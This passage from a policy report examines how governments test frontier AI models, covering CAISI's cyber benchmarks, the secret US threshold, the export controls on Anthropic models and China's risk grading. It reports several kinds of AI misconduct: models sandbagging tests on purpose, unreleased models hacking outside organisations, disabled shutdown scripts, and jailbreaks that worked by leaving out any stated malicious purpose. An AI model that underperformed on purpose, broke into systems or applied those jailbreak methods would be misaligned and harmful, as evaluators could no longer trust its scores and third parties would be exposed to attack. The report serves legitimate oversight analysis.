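#### GLM-5.2

The method is clearest in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai released the model on June 16, 2026. CAISI first reproduced two of the developer's own benchmark results, to make sure that it had set the model up properly, and then ran nine benchmarks in four fields. Four of them show the pattern (scores in percent):

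| Benchmark | What the model must do | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive | Solve 285 hard hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | Rewrite command-line programs in another programming language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
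| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

The four models score almost the same on the science questions and on the three mathematics benchmarks, where every score is 95 or higher. Tests that easy can no longer separate the models. The large gaps are in hacking and programming. PortBench is also private, so a developer can't have trained on its answers. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

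CAISI combines the benchmarks into one scale with item response theory, a statistical method from the design of school examinations. It estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together, so that solving a hard task counts for more than solving an easy one. On this scale, a lead of *d* points multiplies the odds of solving a task by

10^(d/400)

A lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a given task. If the weaker model solves that task 20 percent of the time, its odds are 1 to 4. The stronger model's odds are 10 to 4, so it solves it about 71 percent of the time.

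CAISI can also use the scale to express a capability gap as time, by finding when an American model first reached the same level. GLM-5.2 was similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier, and similar in cyber capability to Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

Other tests measured whether GLM-5.2 would refuse to help with an attack. CAISI gave it 30 openly malicious requests, first plainly and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The model refused most of them both with and without the jailbreak. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten ExploitBench tasks without stating a malicious purpose. The safeguards seem to react more to the wording of a request than to the work itself, so a competent attacker would leave out any mention of a malicious purpose.

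CAISI's biology test measured how willing a model was to answer sensitive questions, by recording how often it answered and in how much detail. GLM-5.2 answered more often than the American models and less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so a model could do badly on the test by confidently giving useless advice. It is harder to measure how much a model actually helps someone trying to make a weapon, which NIST calls "uplift". NIST has published draft guidance on measuring it, with comments open until February 22, 2027.

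All the refusal results are also a best case, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its trained refusals, as CAISI points out.

#### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model together and reported their results on July 23 in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

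*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent on ExploitBench, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models. The gap was wider for arbitrary code execution, the benchmark's most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The best American models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 on none.

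The second test was a cyber range called "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. They cautioned that the range has no human defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a path through the network that its designers built in deliberately.

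Before the planned release of the model's weights, two governments had found that the model could sometimes carry out a complete network attack and would not refuse to try. Neither government had authority over Moonshot or had said beforehand what result would be too dangerous.

### Did any result meet a threshold set in advance?

The GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 reports compare each model with others, with verdicts such as "similar to Opus 4.6" or "significantly below" the frontier, and neither measures the model against a limit. Comparison is a sensible way to find out who is ahead, which is one of CAISI's official tasks, but a poor way to find out whether a model is dangerous. A Chinese model that stays six months behind the frontier becomes more capable every month, yet its description stays the same. For example, only a few closed models could once complete the cyber range, but by July 2026 a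 model whose developer planned to give away the weights could complete it occasionally.

A government could use these tests to set a threshold. It might decide, for example, that a model needs special safeguards once it achieves arbitrary code execution on five of the 41 flaws, or once it completes the range at all. CAISI's numbers suggest that the government would first have to resolve several difficulties.

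The choice of benchmark would change which models a threshold covers. A 50 percent threshold on ExploitBench would cover Mythos Preview but not GPT-5.5, while a 60 percent threshold on CTF-Archive would cover both. These benchmarks all test hacking, but they rank the two strongest models differently.

The same model's score can also vary from one test to the next. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24 percent in the joint report on Kimi K3. The difference is too small to matter in a comparison with models at 57 or 76 percent. But if there were a threshold at 23 percent, GLM-5.2 would have been below it in one official report and above it in the other.

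Chance also affects the result when a test is expensive and the tester can run it only a few times. If a model completes the range in 10 percent of attempts, it has about a 35 percent chance (0.9^10) of failing ten times in a row, and the testers might then report that it cannot complete the range. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 0.3 and 45 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

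A threshold would also have to specify how much effort the tester must make. Kimi K3 had a limit of 100 million tokens for each attempt at the range. An attacker willing to pay for more tokens may get further.

These problems can be managed. Examiners in other fields deal with similar ones by repeating tests, fixing the conditions and setting the limit low enough to leave a margin. But nobody has given CAISI the job of making those choices. For cyber capability, the White House gave it to the Treasury Secretary and the directors of the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, who are to develop a classified benchmark and determine the threshold.

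### The order to stop publishing

The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported on June 9, 2026 that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed a week earlier. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much of the work the public should see.

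Budd (2026), a North Carolina senator from the president's Republican Party, wrote on June 26 to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. He supported the NSA's new role and asked that CAISI work alongside it and publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. His request was mild and did not include giving CAISI any power over American developers.

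The pause was short, at least for Chinese models. NIST (2026) released the GLM-5.2 findings on July 17, less than six weeks after the Journal's story, and the Kimi K3 results followed within a week. NIST later added an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August.

These reports use American models for comparison. The GLM-5.2 report gives their names and scores, but the Kimi K3 comparison doesn't name the American models behind its 76.2 percent average, as Shen noted. CAISI may well be testing unreleased American models under its agreements, but the public can't learn from its published evaluations whether any of them did badly or how the developer responded.

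The unit's leadership has been unstable. Chris Fall became director in April 2026 and resigned in July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Arvind Raman, who had been director of NIST for three weeks, took over as acting head. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited the two men to co-manage the unit.

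The move would bring the testers closer to the people who decide AI policy, which might make a bad result harder to ignore but would also make it easier for them to withhold. The move would not give CAISI any new legal power, because only Congress can do that.

### Federal bills on compulsory testing

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in September 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, comes closest to a real evaluation mandate. It would apply to systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the state laws. A new programme in the Department of Energy, which runs the national nuclear laboratories, would do the testing, and CAISI would not be in charge. Developers would have to take part and hand over what the department requested, which could include code, training data and model weights.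 A developer that did not comply could not deploy its system and would pay at least $1 million for each day of violation, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

Even this bill does not set a passing mark. Developers would have to take part in the programme before deploying a model, but a company could cooperate fully, get an alarming result and still release the model. The bill would establish who must test and leave any risk threshold for later, when the department would use what it learned to propose permanent rules to Congress.

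The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* is a discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It is dated June 2, 2026, and has no bill number. It also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and it covers only companies with more than $50 million in yearly revenue. A higher tier begins at $500 million.

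The draft relies on private auditors, which would need a licence and which it calls independent verification organizations. In Illinois, an auditor mainly checks whether a company has kept its own promises. Under the draft, the auditor would also judge whether those promises are good enough to achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The draft's definition of an audit covers the company's framework, governance, risk monitoring and safeguards, but doesn't mention testing the model itself.

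The draft defines risk mitigation as acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking the probability and size of both into account. This is a risk threshold in the sense that Koessler and colleagues described, and unlike the state laws, it considers likelihood. A model with a 1 percent chance of causing $10 billion in damage has an expected loss of $100 million, so it would pass easily if its developer expected it to produce $1 billion in benefits. A model with larger anticipated benefits could carry a larger risk and still pass, and the most capable models will usually be the ones with the largest anticipated benefits.

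The draft counts any "loss of control" of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, whereas the state laws count it only if it causes death or injury. The draft's list of definitions does not include the term, so companies and officials would probably argue about whether a disabled shutdown script qualifies.

The draft would give CAISI its first statutory basis and a long list of duties. CAISI would evaluate American and foreign systems, develop test methods, analyse private auditors' reports and write guidelines. But the guidelines would be voluntary, and much of CAISI's work would rely on information that is public, volunteered by companies or supplied by the auditors. The private auditors would handle the compulsory part of the scheme. The draft also has a section on the "federalization" of state laws on model development, so it would probably displace some of the state rules now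 in force as well as introduce audits.

Neither proposal had become law by early December 2026. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, so supporters will very likely have to reintroduce both proposals in the next Congress.

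## What does the classified US benchmark of 2026 measure, and who decides?

The classified benchmark measures only what President Trump's Executive Order 14409 calls the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the NSA sets the capability threshold. The threshold, test tasks and scoring are all secret. The order places no duty on a developer whose model crosses the threshold. Yet within four weeks of signing the order, the administration had used other means to take two models off the market and restrict the launch of a third.

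### Section 3, step by step

In section 3 of the order, Trump gave the Treasury Secretary and the directors of the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days, until August 1, 2026, to set up the benchmark. They also had to design a voluntary framework, meaning the terms on which developers can show unreleased models to the government. Together these create a path for a new model:

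1. The agencies test AI models for cyber capability and set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing is above the threshold.
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, which get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.
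5. The developer releases the model more widely. The order contains no date or condition for this step.

The threshold depends on cyber capability, so a model that could guide a novice through making a nerve agent but was mediocre at hacking would stay below it. Biden's 2023 order listed weapons and loss of control alongside cyberattack. Cyber capability itself consists of several skills, including finding a flaw, turning it into a working attack and moving through a network. CAISI's public tests ranked the two strongest models differently depending on the benchmark, so it matters which skills the NSA tests. The government hasn't told the public which ones it tests.

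The sentence that gives the NSA director the decision is ambiguous. It begins "Such a determination" and follows a clause about determining the threshold, so it most naturally means that the director sets the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to cover the designation of individual models as well. On either reading, the NSA director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser and the director of CISA, but doesn't need their agreement. The Commerce Department, where CAISI sits, has a consulting role in setting up the process, but the NSA director isn't required to consult it on this decision.

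The order attaches few consequences to crossing the threshold. The developer doesn't have to add safeguards, delay the release or stop training, and officials have no instructions for what to do if they find something alarming during the 30 days. In section 2, Trump also told the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered frontier models where appropriate. The label therefore marks a model as useful to defenders as well as possibly dangerous.

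Section 3(c) rules out using "this section" as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. But the clause applies only to that section, and section 5 preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws. These include export control, which the Commerce Department used ten days later.

### What the 30 days mean

In the White House text, the 30 days come before the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". Press accounts often describe them instead as a review before public release. Breaking Defense wrote of 30 days "prior to publication", and Forlini (2026) also tied the period to public release in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The Congressional Research Service and the Federation of American Scientists describe the period correctly.

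The difference affects how long a launch can take. Suppose a developer gives the government access on September 1 and uses the full 30 days. Trusted partners get the model on October 1. If they need three weeks to find and repair flaws in their own systems, the public gets it on October 22, 51 days after the government did. The order sets no limit on the partners' period, so the total could be much longer. But the 30 days is a maximum, so a two-day review would also comply.

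An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Trump rejected it in May, hours before a planned signing ceremony, and told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of the American lead over China. Breaking Defense reported that David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, called the change to 30 days a "game changer" because laboratories could now take part without delaying their releases. His claim is plausible for the government's own period, which can overlap with a developer's final tests, but less plausible once the partners' period is added.

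The 30-day review period also starts only if the company plans to release the model outside the company. If it keeps the model for its own staff, there is no release date to count back from, so the period never starts, however capable the model is. The company could still ask whether the model is above the threshold, but it doesn't have to.

### The August 2026 framework

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying the voluntary framework was complete by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4 the White House showed the text to a larger group, including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and several smaller companies, Forlini reported. Attendees could not scan or photograph it, so the companies have since relied largely on memory, according to Axios.

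Most of what the public knows comes from people briefed on that meeting. They described these terms to Axios:

- A covered frontier model is a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks.
- Open models are outside the framework, and nothing in it restricts them once their developers have released them.
- During the 30 days the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it.
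- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, so no single office is in charge.

The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. One source told Axios that the government's definition of a new frontier model is basically "you know what I mean". This is hard to reconcile with the order, which covers a model if it passes a cyber threshold. Perhaps officials use the loose description to pick models for testing and the classified threshold to decide which ones are covered, but nobody has confirmed that.

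The framework has a large gap because it excludes open models. Most leading Chinese developers publish their weights, and one of their models, Kimi K3, completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The NSA can presumably test such a model on the benchmark, since the order doesn't limit testing to American models. But under the framework as reported, a score above the threshold would have no consequences. The administration was considering extending the framework to open models, according to the Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026).

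Officials encouraged companies to share models as close to public release as possible. This probably makes the tests more accurate, because late training and safeguards can change how a model behaves. It also means the review normally comes after the developer has finished most of the training, too late to stop the model from being built.

A model can do damage before that point. In July OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic later confirmed that its models had broken into other organisations three times. According to Axios, the final framework had no process for companies to publicly report incidents caused by their unreleased models.

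The White House doesn't claim that the framework is classified. An official told Axios that when things are unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone." Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued for it on September 1. It argued in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) that Trump had ordered secrecy only for the benchmarking method. Semafor reported that a coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology also asked the administration to release the framework. The framework was still secret on October 13, when Conner listed the open questions about it, and the White House does not appear to have published it since.

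### The export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

The government's first major intervention came before the benchmark was due. On June 12 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that barred all foreign nationals from using its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. and had ninety minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy. It disabled both models for all customers.

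#### The stated reason

The letter cited national security but gave no specific details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood the concern to be a jailbreak of Fable 5. The risk-analysis firm RANE (2026) wrote that the order reportedly followed a report from Amazon about a jailbreak that gave access to Mythos 5, and that the White House worried about China's access to the model. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, citing Axios, reported that officials had already failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

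Anthropic disputed how serious the finding was. It said the technique was essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It also said that the demonstration it reviewed had turned up only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an interest in playing the finding down, but CyberScoop's *Where's the Trump administration line on AI regulation?* also reported that the capabilities described in the private-sector reports behind the decision already existed in older, open-source and Chinese models.

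The dispute was largely about safeguards, but the classified benchmark tests capability and may not cover them. A model with strong hacking skills would be above a capability threshold even with excellent safeguards, and one with modest skills might stay below it despite weak safeguards.

Anthropic said that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible for any developer currently. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to withdraw a model, the government would have to stop essentially all new releases by the leading companies. Anthropic also said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

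#### The legal basis

The legal authority came from export control law, not from Executive Order 14409. The government had not published its order in the case, or the legal basis for it, when Just Security, a law and policy site, analysed the case. Just Security thought the most likely basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. The department has often used these notices, known as "is-informed" letters, to restrict shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

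It is less clear that the same law covers the use of an AI model. Under export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). But a foreign customer who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer, not a copy of the model. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog noted that the letter imposed the licence requirement on the models themselves, and questioned whether giving someone access to a model is an export. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of the law unprecedented. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

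Biden's abandoned AI diffusion rule applied to model weights sent abroad, whereas the letter covered foreign nationals who used the models through Anthropic's service, even though the weights never left the company.

#### How the controls ended

In late June the government let a small group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On June 30 it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In a letter that Reuters saw and DW reported, Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote that the government had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. The letter ended the licence requirement for exports, re-exports and transfers within a country, including deemed exports, according to the text quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

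No test score that Anthropic had to reach is publicly known. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, concluded from the 18-day shutdown that the United States lacked both a trusted, standard way to evaluate such risks and a proportionate way to respond to them. If the concern was a single jailbreak, the government could have asked for a fix by a set date and restricted the models only if the fix failed.

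### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 on June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline. The company had planned to open the model to everyone, but at the government's request it began with a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman called this "bad news" in a post. OpenAI said it didn't believe this kind of access process should become the "long-term default" (RANE, 2026).

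On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch by OpenAI, and the model came out the next day. The limited stage had lasted 13 days, and the government appears to have decided when it would end. Executive Order 14409 gives officials a say in choosing trusted partners, but not in when the developer can release the model to the general public.

The Commerce Department issued no public order in OpenAI's case. OpenAI agreed to a request two weeks after Anthropic had lost access to its own market. Both cases came before the framework was finished, so they are better evidence of how the administration uses its power than of how the framework operates now. Later in July, according to Forlini, Google announced that officials had received access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before its launch, and no dispute has been reported.

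### Is the arrangement voluntary?

The White House says developers cooperate by choice, and the text of the order supports this. The order sets no penalty for developers that stay out and does not require them to have a licence. Trump probably could not have gone further by executive order alone. Just Security argued that a compulsory permit scheme would need statutory authority, which the order does not invoke, and that the courts would otherwise block it immediately.

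In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress), Adam Conner bases his case on what the administration has done. He accepts that no single step amounts to licensing, but argues that the administration's current powers to set the standard, influence who gets early access and approve the public launch date together work like a licence. A developer that has seen what happened to Anthropic will treat the administration's requests as orders. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same conclusion by June 26.

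The main question is whether a leading developer could refuse a request and still launch its model. The June cases suggest that it couldn't count on this. Anthropic reportedly declined to pause its release and then faced export controls, while OpenAI complied and launched fully within two weeks. But these are only two cases, and the Amazon report may have changed the government's view of Anthropic's models in between. There is much less evidence since August, because outsiders can't tell whether officials have asked for further delays or whether any developer has refused.

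"Licensing" may be too generous a term, because a licensing law would normally include published criteria, a deadline for the decision and a way to appeal. Developers have none of these protections if the government acts through private requests and emergency export controls. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but wants Congress to consider a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

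The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* was more favourable to the order. It argued that a workable mandatory system would need a government benchmark that can measure when a model has become dangerous, and that this is a sturdier foundation than Biden's order provided. This seems right about the design, since Biden's order used a compute threshold and had no test score. But a legislature that wanted to make the benchmark compulsory would have to tell companies how to comply, and the current secrecy makes that difficult.

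### Who checks the NSA?

The Federation of American Scientists objected that, in its reading, the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and no qualified outsider can catch a mistake. This objection applies whether or not the scheme is voluntary.

Mistakes are possible even if everyone acts in good faith. Scores vary between test runs, as CAISI's did for GLM-5.2, so a model near the NSA's threshold could fall on either side of it. The developer might never learn that the result was close, because officials share their assessments only "as appropriate".

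The federation proposed that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors. They already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The federation also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for trusted partners.

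Outside assessors would probably help more with technical errors than with political pressure. Although the centres would be independent of the AI companies, they work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would not be entirely independent of the agency they were checking.

### What secrecy protects and what it costs

The White House has argued that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret because national security tests could contain classified information, TechRadar reported. It has given little detail, but there is a good case for keeping the test tasks secret. A realistic hacking test might include unrepaired software flaws, and publishing them would help attackers. The tasks might also reveal which methods the NSA knows about. Developers could train a model on published tasks to make it look more capable than it is, or train it to fail them if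 they wanted to avoid the label.

The case for a secret threshold is weaker. Secrecy would keep a developer from aiming just below the exact value, as it can with 10^26 operations, but a developer that doesn't know even roughly where the threshold lies can't plan for it or contest its result. It is unclear how much Trump meant to classify. Axios reported that the threshold is classified, whereas Protect Democracy argued that only the method is. The order uses the word "classified" to describe the "benchmarking process".

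There is little security reason to keep the whole framework secret. According to Axios, it should cover matters such as confidentiality, intellectual property protection and which trusted partners get early access. The government could publish most of those rules without revealing any test tasks, and withhold sensitive details about secure facilities.

Companies outside the August meeting bear much of the burden. Nolan (2026) reported critics' warning that Washington may be quietly deciding who gets a head start in AI. The same concern applies to the choice of trusted partners. A bank that gets a powerful model a month before its competitors can find and fix its own flaws first, and nobody has published the criteria for choosing partners. Conner offered a more political example, in which the government gives early access before an election to the Republican National Committee but not to the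 Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that this has happened, but without published criteria or a list of partners, outsiders would have trouble finding out if it did.

Secrecy also makes it hard to judge whether the scheme's benefits justify its burdens. CyberScoop reports that Britain's AI Security Institute estimates open-source and foreign models are four to seven months behind the American frontier. If so, 30 days of preparation would be a useful part of the time defenders have before similar capabilities become widely available. Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber coordinator, doubted that export controls and similar limits gain enough time to justify the burden on law-abiding defenders. The government also hasn't published how many flaws officials and trusted partners have found and repaired during the reviews, which we would need to know to settle the question.

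Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to do the work, because the public can question one more easily than it can question the national security agencies. A civilian agency wouldn't guarantee openness, since administration officials reportedly told CAISI, which is civilian, to pause its public reports in June. But a civilian agency could still publish its rules and reasons while the NSA kept the most sensitive tasks secret.

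## How does China grade AI risks, and do the grades have numbers?

China's scale for AI risk is public, unlike the American cyber threshold. TC260 introduced it in September 2025, with five levels from low to extremely serious. Published accounts describe the levels in words and give no numerical cutoffs between them. A high grade creates no legal duty so far, because the documents that contain grades are guidance or drafts.

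| Document | Date | What it grades | Effect on a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework 1.0 | September 2024 | Nothing yet; proposes registration above unspecified thresholds | Advice |
| Framework 2.0 | September 2025 | AI risks, in five levels | Advice |
| Emergency response guide | September 2025 | AI incidents, in four levels | Advice |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | October 2025 | Nothing | Binding law, but the tasks fall on the state |
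| Draft grading standard | July 2026 | AI applications, in five levels | None yet; probably a recommended standard once final |
| Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | AI risks, by the same three factors as 2.0 | Advice |

### The thresholds that version 1.0 left open

TC260 came closest to an American-style threshold in its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), which proposed registering AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold", along with systems in certain industries. Registered systems would need safety protection at every stage from design to maintenance.

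The phrase seems to combine a compute threshold with a capability threshold. The second half is ambiguous in Chinese, because 推理, the usual word for reasoning, also means inference, or running a trained model. TC260 may have meant only the computing power a system uses once deployed.

TC260 gave no value for either threshold and doesn't appear to have set one since. It also didn't name an office to keep the register. The CAC does register AI services, and had registered more than 700 generative AI models by the end of 2025, according to China Briefing, a business news site run by the consultancy Dezan Shira. But developers had to register because they offered a service to the public, not because their models had passed a level of computing or reasoning capacity.

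Version 1.0's wording on weapons help for non-experts and automated cyberattacks is very close to that of President Biden's executive order from the year before. TC260 added missiles but, unlike Biden, gave no number of computing operations as a proxy for these dangers.

In version 1.0, TC260 listed loss of control under ethical risks and warned that AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. A table at the end of the framework pairs each risk with countermeasures. The countermeasure for loss of control is emergency management for AI systems in key sectors, such as government departments and critical infrastructure. That might help a power company whose AI system misbehaves, but it would do much less for a developer whose model copies itself out of the laboratory. It also includes no test that could show the danger in advance.

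### The five levels in version 2.0

In version 1.0, TC260 had only introduced the idea of grading AI systems. Version 2.0, released on September 15, 2025, has five levels of risk, which SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* translates as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. Three factors determine the level:

- the application scenario, meaning where and for what purpose people use the system;
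- the level of intelligence, meaning how capable the system is;
- the scale of the application, meaning how widely people use it.

These factors suit many everyday harms. A biased loan-scoring system does more damage at a national bank than at a village cooperative, and more still if nobody reviews its decisions. The factors suit weapons less well, because a model that can guide someone through making a nerve agent is dangerous even if only a hundred people use it, since it takes only one of them to make the weapon. They are also hard to apply to a model that is still in its developer's laboratory and has no application or outside users. Executive Order 14409 has a similar gap for models that a company keeps to itself.

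Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compared version 1.0 to a declaration and version 2.0, with its more than 30 measures for different stages of a system's life, to an instruction manual. The CAC's own announcement, in Geopolitechs' translation, was more tentative about the levels, referring to "exploring risk grading methods". Sheehan and Singer found the grading system "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic". TC260 wants each sector's regulators to adapt the system to their field, so a banking regulator would define what counts as a major risk for a bank. It is less clear who would do this for a general-purpose model, which is not confined to one sector.

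#### Weapons and loss of control

In version 2.0, TC260 attributed part of the weapons danger to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents and uses them in its answer. One of its countermeasures, also proposed in version 1.0, was to keep sensitive material about weapons out of the training data. This does little about documents the model looks up after training.

To address loss of control, TC260 wanted people to keep the final decision at critical stages of an AI system. It also suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control" for "extreme situations", which is the closest the framework comes to a halt. Sheehan and Singer report no definition of an extreme situation, so whoever controls the switch would have to decide when to use it. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important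 updates in version 2.0 because it brought them into Chinese policy.

### What version 3.0 adds

Version 3.0, released on September 14, 2026, is the latest edition. TC260 kept the three grading factors and put its grading principles in an appendix. According to 央广网, the new version places more emphasis on grading and on matching safety measures to the level of risk.

TC260 has expressed more concern about extreme harm over time. In version 1.0, it promised timely action against risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights. The same passage in version 3.0 also covers risks to human survival and development. TC260 also calls for research into shared guidelines for catastrophic AI risks, which suggests it doesn't think adequate ones exist yet.

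In version 3.0, TC260 describes models that did badly in tests on purpose. These models also show that the level of intelligence, the second grading factor, is hard to assess. Such a model would look less capable than it is, so its application might get a lower grade than it should.

### The draft grading standard

Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal national standard on classification and grading. It published the draft on July 15, 2026. The draft concerns AI applications, and it is for the developers and operators who grade their own products. As China Briefing describes it, the method works roughly like this:

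1. The company classifies its application by scenario (such as finance or healthcare), by task (such as content generation, decision support or autonomous control) and by how capable and autonomous the system is.
2. It identifies the risks, with the help of an appendix that lists them in five domains: cyber systems, information, the physical world, cognition and derivative risks, and ethics.
3. It considers how likely each risk is and how severe the result would be, and assigns one of five levels.
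4. The highest and strictest result becomes the grade of the whole application.
5. The company reassesses the grade as circumstances change.

The levels' English names differ slightly from those in version 2.0, probably only because of translation. Scale is no longer a factor in classifying an application, though it presumably still affects severity, since a failure that reaches more people does more harm. China Briefing gives no figure for what counts as likely or severe, and no formula for combining the two.

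#### Grading a water plant

Suppose a city lets an AI agent run the pumps and the chlorine dosing at its water treatment plant. The scenario is a public service, the task is autonomous control, and the agent is highly autonomous. An assessor might then grade the risks as follows:

| Domain | Example of a risk | Likelihood | Severity | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber systems | An attacker takes over the agent | Low | High | Major |
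| Information | The agent publishes a wrong water-quality report | Medium | Low | Moderate |
| Physical world | A wrong chlorine dose makes residents ill | Low | High | Major |
| Cognition and derivative risks | Staff forget how to run the plant by hand | High | Medium | Considerable |
| Ethics | Nobody is clearly responsible after an accident | Medium | Medium | Moderate |

The application as a whole is a major risk because that is the highest level in the last column. A second assessor might expect a wrong dose to reach half the city before anyone noticed, and grade it as extremely serious. Because no numbers define levels of likelihood and severity such as "high", the two assessors can't settle their disagreement by measurement.

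The operator could also lower the grade by changing the design. If an engineer had to approve every change in the dose, the task would become decision support instead of autonomous control, and the physical risk might fall to considerable. But the overall grade would stay major until the operator also dealt with the cyber risk, which would still be major. China Briefing advises companies to learn the grading logic early and design their products around a target level. Adding an approval step to reach a lower grade is a good result only if the engineer really checks each change instead of approving everything without looking.

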